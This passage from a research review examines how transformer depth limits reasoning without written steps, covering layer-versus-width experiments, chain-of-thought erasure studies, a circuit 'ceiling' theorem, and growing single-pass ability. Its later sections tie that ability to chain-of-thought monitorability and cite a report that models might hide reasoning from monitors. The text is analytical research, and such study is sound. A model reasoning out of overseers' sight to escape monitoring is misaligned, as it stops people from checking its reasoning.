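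Merrill and Sabharwal trained their networks on gradually longer lists, and adding layers did steadily increase the length of list the networks could handle. The order of the training data may therefore determine whether a network uses its extra layers at all.

### When width does as well

In experiments by Yehudai and colleagues, shallow, wide networks with about 100,000 weights each matched deep ones. One layer with vectors of 125 numbers did about as well as ten layers with vectors of 40 at deciding whether a graph of 100 vertices was connected. Each token contained a full list of one vertex's connections, so much of the work was storing and comparing those lists, which favours width.

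Counting blocks of letters is nearly the opposite case. Yang and colleagues tried widths of 256 and 512 for each number of layers. Doubling the width roughly quadruples a layer's weights, so their wide one-layer network was about the size of a narrow four-layer one. But one layer mostly failed on four blocks, while two layers handled them perfectly. Together with the proof that one layer cannot solve the task at every length, this is some of the clearest evidence that depth can matter independently of size.

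### Trainability and computing budgets

A very deep network may do badly because it is hard to train. In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), standard transformers with the same number of weights and training tokens predicted text best with 24 layers and got worse with more, up to 64. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) reports the same pattern in models with about 1.1 billion weights, where loss rose from 2.82 with 24 layers to 2.98 with 80. One likely reason is that the later layers of a very deep network can end up passing their input on almost unchanged, as *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) explains.

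The depth at which adding layers stops helping depends partly on the network's design and training settings. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained networks of up to 512 layers. Common designs diverged, got worse or stopped improving at various depths, while a modified design kept improving almost up to 512 layers. *Don't be lazy* (2025) found that settings tuned on shallow networks often don't suit deep ones, and that with a suitable scaling rule, deep, narrow models remain close to the best compute efficiency. Comparisons that use the same settings at every depth can therefore make deep networks look worse than they are.

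All four comparisons measured text prediction, which may be a poor guide to reasoning. Ye and colleagues point out that mathematics is such a small part of ordinary training text that a large advantage in it could go unnoticed in the average loss.

A deeper network also takes longer to run than a shallower one with the same number of weights, because layers have to run one after another. Petty and colleagues found that the time per training step grew roughly in proportion to depth. In a fixed number of hours, a shallower model could train on more data, and the multi-hop experiments show how much that can matter. Petty and colleagues therefore recommend making models shallower than usual, which is sensible for saving time but doesn't settle whether some problems need the extra layers.

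### Telling a depth limit from a failure of learning

If the number of layers is the constraint, a network should fail on long chains even when trained on plenty of them. Adding layers should help, while more data, longer training, gradually harder lessons and moderate extra width should not. By this standard, the 12-layer network's initial failure on four hops was a failure of learning, because training on more questions fixed it. The case of the four-layer network in school mathematics is less clear. Extra width did not help, but the comparison did not vary the amount of data or the order of the lessons.

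Testing the same network on a similar problem that needs less depth, such as one with three objects instead of five, can also help show whether depth caused a failure. If the network fails on both problems in the same way, depth is probably not the main cause. In some cases, researchers can show directly that a network is deep enough by setting its weights by hand, as Chiang and Cholak did for parity.

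A successful training run shows that suitable weights exist, but even many failed runs can't prove that they don't. For example, Sesodia and colleagues' ordinary 32-layer network learned its task only at a lower learning rate.

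## Measurements on large language models with and without written reasoning

Large language models became known for failing at long multiplication when they had to answer immediately. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 percent of the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication problems with answers, and it did very well on numbers of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. They concluded that models mostly piece together fragments of calculations from their training data and don't learn a general procedure.

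Multiplication is in TC0, even though people do it serially by carrying digits from right to left. A circuit can multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other in parallel, and threshold gates can add up the results in constant depth. A model that writes the product from the left has to work out many of the carries before it writes the first few digits, but a shallow method can do this too. GPT-4's failures are therefore better evidence that it hadn't learned such a method than that it had too few layers.

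GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent of a set of fairly easy competition problems when answering immediately, and 51 percent with filler tokens. The strongest models of late 2026 can solve much harder problems.

### Direct answers and written steps

Researchers have compared answering directly with writing out steps since at least 2021. Kurtulush cites an experiment by Karl Cobbe and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on grade-school word problems. The model solved 20.6 percent of the problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2 percent when trained to give only the final answer.

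Kurtulush made the same comparison in 2026 with three newer models and five benchmarks, and registered the predictions before most of the results came in. Written steps should help a great deal on problems with many dependent steps, and should make no difference or even do harm on problems with few. Direct answers could be at most 32 tokens long on most of the tests, while written reasoning could run to 2,048. This table gives accuracy in percent, first for direct answers and then with written steps:

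| Benchmark | Predicted effect of written steps | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | Gain | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Gain | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | Moderate gain | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |
| MMLU (school and professional knowledge) | None or a loss | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
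| ARC-Challenge (school science) | None or a loss | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |

The large gains in mathematics fit the prediction, but written steps did not lower scores on the two knowledge tests. The only loss was on programming, where the smaller Qwen model did much worse when it reasoned first. Kurtulush has no explanation for this. Programming is also a poor test of single-pass ability, because the direct answers could run to 256 tokens and a model can build on the code it has already written.

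The knowledge tests are also hard to interpret. The models may have seen many of the questions in training, and direct scores as high as 95 percent left little room for improvement. So the lack of a gain doesn't show that the questions need little serial computation.

Comparing easier and harder problems within one benchmark gives better evidence. Kurtulush sorted the word problems by the number of calculations in the solution and the competition problems, more roughly, by the number of equations. These are the results for the larger Qwen model:

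| Steps | Word problems, direct | Word problems, written | Competition, direct | Competition, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 45.5% | 88.3% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 31.0% | 88.4% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 21.7% | 85.1% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

Kurtulush reports the same pattern for programming, but those figures can't be right. Direct accuracies of 28.6, 17.7 and 0 percent in the three main groups would mean about 16 percent overall, but the main result is 62.2 percent.

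A limit on serial steps could explain why direct accuracy drops on longer problems, but so could the greater number of calculations. A model that gets each calculation right 80 percent of the time gets six out of six right only 26 percent of the time, whether the calculations are serial or parallel. This second explanation fits the word problems less well than the competition problems, because accuracy on the word problems stays level up to three steps and then falls sharply. However, longer problems may also have more text and larger numbers, which could lower accuracy too.

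Kurtulush also acknowledges that written steps add both serial computation and total computation, so the gain could come from either. Kurtulush classes both mathematics benchmarks as P-complete, but that label describes how a problem behaves as it grows without limit, so we can't infer much from it about word problems with two to eight steps.

### The highest accuracy a shallow circuit can reach

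For some artificial tasks, theory predicts how much accuracy a model should lose without its written steps. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can reach on it. For circuits of depth d with at most nˢ gates, the ceiling is

the maximum over circuits C of Pr[C(x, r) = y(x)],

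where x is a random question of length n, y(x) is the right answer, and r is a string of random bits that the circuit may use. Earlier theorems concern circuits that must be right on every question, while this definition allows for partial success.

Lists of random rearrangements show the range. With all 120 rearrangements of five objects, the ceiling is 1/60, since counting swaps rules out half of the results. A5 is the version with only the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. Its ceiling is also 1/60, which is no better than guessing. Adding numbers on a clock with 60 hours has just as many possible answers, but its ceiling is 1. (The two low ceilings depend on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1.)

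The main theorem applies when someone replaces a model's chain of thought, before the model answers, with dots, random words, or anything else that a shallow circuit can produce from the question. The original chain then has no effect on the answer, which comes from the shallow replacement circuit followed by one forward pass. Together these form a constant-depth circuit, so accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained. The same limit holds if the model runs a fixed number of forward passes or repeats a block of layers a fixed number of times.

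He and colleagues also prove that no shallow circuit can imitate the chain of a model whose accuracy exceeds the ceiling. If the model is right 90 percent of the time and the ceiling is 20 percent, then for any shallow imitator, the probability of some set of chains differs from the model's by at least 70 percentage points. They further show that one forward pass can read the correct answer off the finished chain at least as often as the model answers correctly, because the model produces its answer in one pass once the chain ends.

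In tests of the predictions on small transformers, four-layer networks that wrote every running result solved A5 lists of 8 to 128 items perfectly. When this chain of results was replaced, they scored between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, where guessing gives 1.7 percent. Networks that went through reinforcement learning with rewards only for the final answer scored 71 to 80 percent on lists of 32 items, and also fell to chance without their chains.

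Other networks wrote no chain but were trained on the correct running result at every position. With two layers they tracked about the first 8 rearrangements, with four about 30, and with eight about 110. Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line for the same set of 60 rearrangements gives about 31 for eight layers and reaches 110 at about 17 layers. The two experiments measured success somewhat differently, but a gap this large suggests that training greatly affects how many rearrangements a network can track with a given number of layers.

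He and colleagues also trained networks to write only every k-th running result, and none beat chance. They take this as a sign that the chain's length must grow with the input. But a chain that records every second or third result does grow with the input, and the four-layer networks without a chain could handle about 30 rearrangements in one pass. These failures therefore look like failures of learning.

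### What erasing a chain proves

A model can depend on its chain even when the task doesn't require one. He and colleagues trained networks to add numbers on a 60-hour clock. Networks that had learned to write out running totals fell to chance accuracy when the researchers erased the totals, while networks with the same number of layers, trained without a chain, solved lists of 128 numbers. The first group had never learned to do the addition in a single pass.

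The tests on larger models have the same problem. He et al. gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters a verbal version of the A5 task. The prompt named 60 orientations of an object, described a list of rotations, and stated what each rotation does to each orientation. Without written reasoning, no model scored above 3 percent, even on lists of four rotations. But the models did equally badly on the 60-hour clock, so their failure on A5 can't be attributed to limited serial depth.

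The models also did poorly when they could write out their reasoning. The largest one scored 62 percent on lists of four and 29 percent on lists of eight with its full chain, and no model scored above 7.5 percent on longer lists. He and colleagues, who limited chains to 2,048 tokens, present the decline on longer lists as support for their theory. But on a list of 12, that limit leaves about 170 tokens per rotation, which should be plenty for looking up one result. The models more likely made mistakes in the individual steps or failed to carry them out in order.

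The best-known results in the paper come from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The researchers let four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters finish their reasoning, then replaced that reasoning and forced the models to answer immediately. The models' scores on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and by 69 on the 2025 AIME.

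These large losses show that the models needed the content of the chains. The number of tokens can't explain the losses, because the filler was as long as the chain it replaced. The choice of replacement changed accuracy by at most 11 points, which suggests that the loss wasn't due to one oddly formatted prompt.

The losses don't show that the problems are out of reach for a single forward pass. After erasure, the models still solved 13 to 33 percent of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most. By the theorem,

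accuracy after erasure ≤ ceiling.

A score of 33 percent would therefore mean that the ceiling is at least 33 percent, and it could be 95 percent. Strictly speaking, the ceiling on a fixed set of 500 problems is 100 percent, because a circuit could store all the answers.

Erasure may also underestimate what these models could have learned to do in one pass. Hagendorff (2025) argues that reinforcement learning on long chains teaches models to spread their reasoning over many tokens and avoid large internal steps. If so, a model trained to write at length could lose more from erasure than an equally deep model trained to answer at once.

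He and colleagues also cut chains short, which turns out to measure something simpler. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, accuracy closely followed the share of problems for which the remaining text already contained the answer:

| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Answer already in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain of thought changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the model only had to find the sentence that gave the answer. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the whole chain, although the answer still appeared intact in 33 to 45 percent of the shuffled chains. He et al. attribute the drop to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order. A simpler explanation is that the answer was one number among many, with nothing nearby to mark it.

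### How hard a problem models can solve at once

*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) tracks single-pass ability across models by converting it into human time. Each model must answer easy mathematics problems immediately. Its time horizon is the time a person would need for problems that the model gets right half the time.

Greenblatt obtained the human times by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long the median AIME participant would take, and considers the estimates roughly reasonable. If they are all off by the same factor, the horizons of all models shift together, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any one model's horizon in minutes.

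*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) presents results from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before release. According to a Chinese news report on this work, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), without written steps GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. For the models tested before it, the figure was at most about 6 minutes.

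The models in the erasure experiments were much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so their scores without written reasoning are a poor guide to what today's models can do in a single forward pass. GPT-6 Astra may immediately answer a problem that Qwen3-32B could solve only by writing out its reasoning.

Forty minutes of human work also doesn't involve seven times as many serial steps as six minutes. A student may spend most of the time on approaches that lead nowhere or on independent checks, which a network could do in parallel, and the solution itself can be three lines long.

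### Why single-pass ability has grown

Models that predict ordinary text better also tend to solve harder problems without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that this ability improves as perplexity falls in the base model (the model after it has learned to predict text but before any further training). Some architecture changes also improve it. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) also finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without a chain of thought.

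The simplest explanation would be that newer models have more layers or use them more than once. GPT-6 Astra, as draganover notes, is reportedly a looped transformer, which could account for part of the jump from 6 to 40 minutes.

Depth can't be the whole explanation, though. In Kurtulush's tests, Llama-3.1-8B had 32 layers and answered 13.8 percent of the word problems directly, while Qwen-2.5-7B had 28 layers and answered 23.1 percent. The 64-layer Qwen model reached 39.9 percent, but it also had more than four times as many parameters as Qwen-2.5-7B. Model size also confounds the correlation with perplexity, because larger models usually predict text better and have more layers.

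Better use of the existing layers is at least as plausible, because models leave much of their capacity unused. The model in Lee's experiment usually failed to combine even two rearrangements, which needs very little depth. Filler tokens nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on short chains of equations, and further training could plausibly produce an equal gain at the same depth.

A model can also skip steps by remembering their results. If it has memorized the products of all pairs of two-digit numbers, it can multiply two four-digit numbers with four lookups and some addition, whereas the school method needs 16 products of single digits. In competition mathematics, a stored formula can replace a long calculation. Dziri and colleagues gave a similar account of multiplication, but used it to explain why models fail on larger problems. With enough stored results, a model can solve fairly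 large problems this way.

Kurtulush tested whether the models were recalling specific answers by changing the names and numbers in the word problems. Accuracy without written steps fell by 3.9 points for the smaller Qwen model and 9.5 for the larger one, and rose slightly for Llama. Written steps still added 60 to 65 points. So recall of specific answers contributed little, except perhaps in the largest model. But the altered problems kept the structure of the originals, so a model that had memorised the method for each type of problem would still have solved them.

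Some of the growth may also come from shallow methods for problems that people solve step by step. A model could learn such a method for multiplication in training, and a competition problem may have a short solution that few students find. Perplexity doesn't help decide between these explanations, since a base model that predicts text better may well have stored more results, learned more methods and made better use of its layers.

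Random A5 lists would separate the explanations better than competition problems do, because stored results help little with them and nobody knows a constant-depth method for solving them. The 60-hour clock could control for trouble with the task format. If a new model handled longer A5 lists in one pass than an older one did, and both were already perfect on the clock, the likely cause would be more depth or better use of it. Deciding between these would require knowing how many layers each model applies per token.
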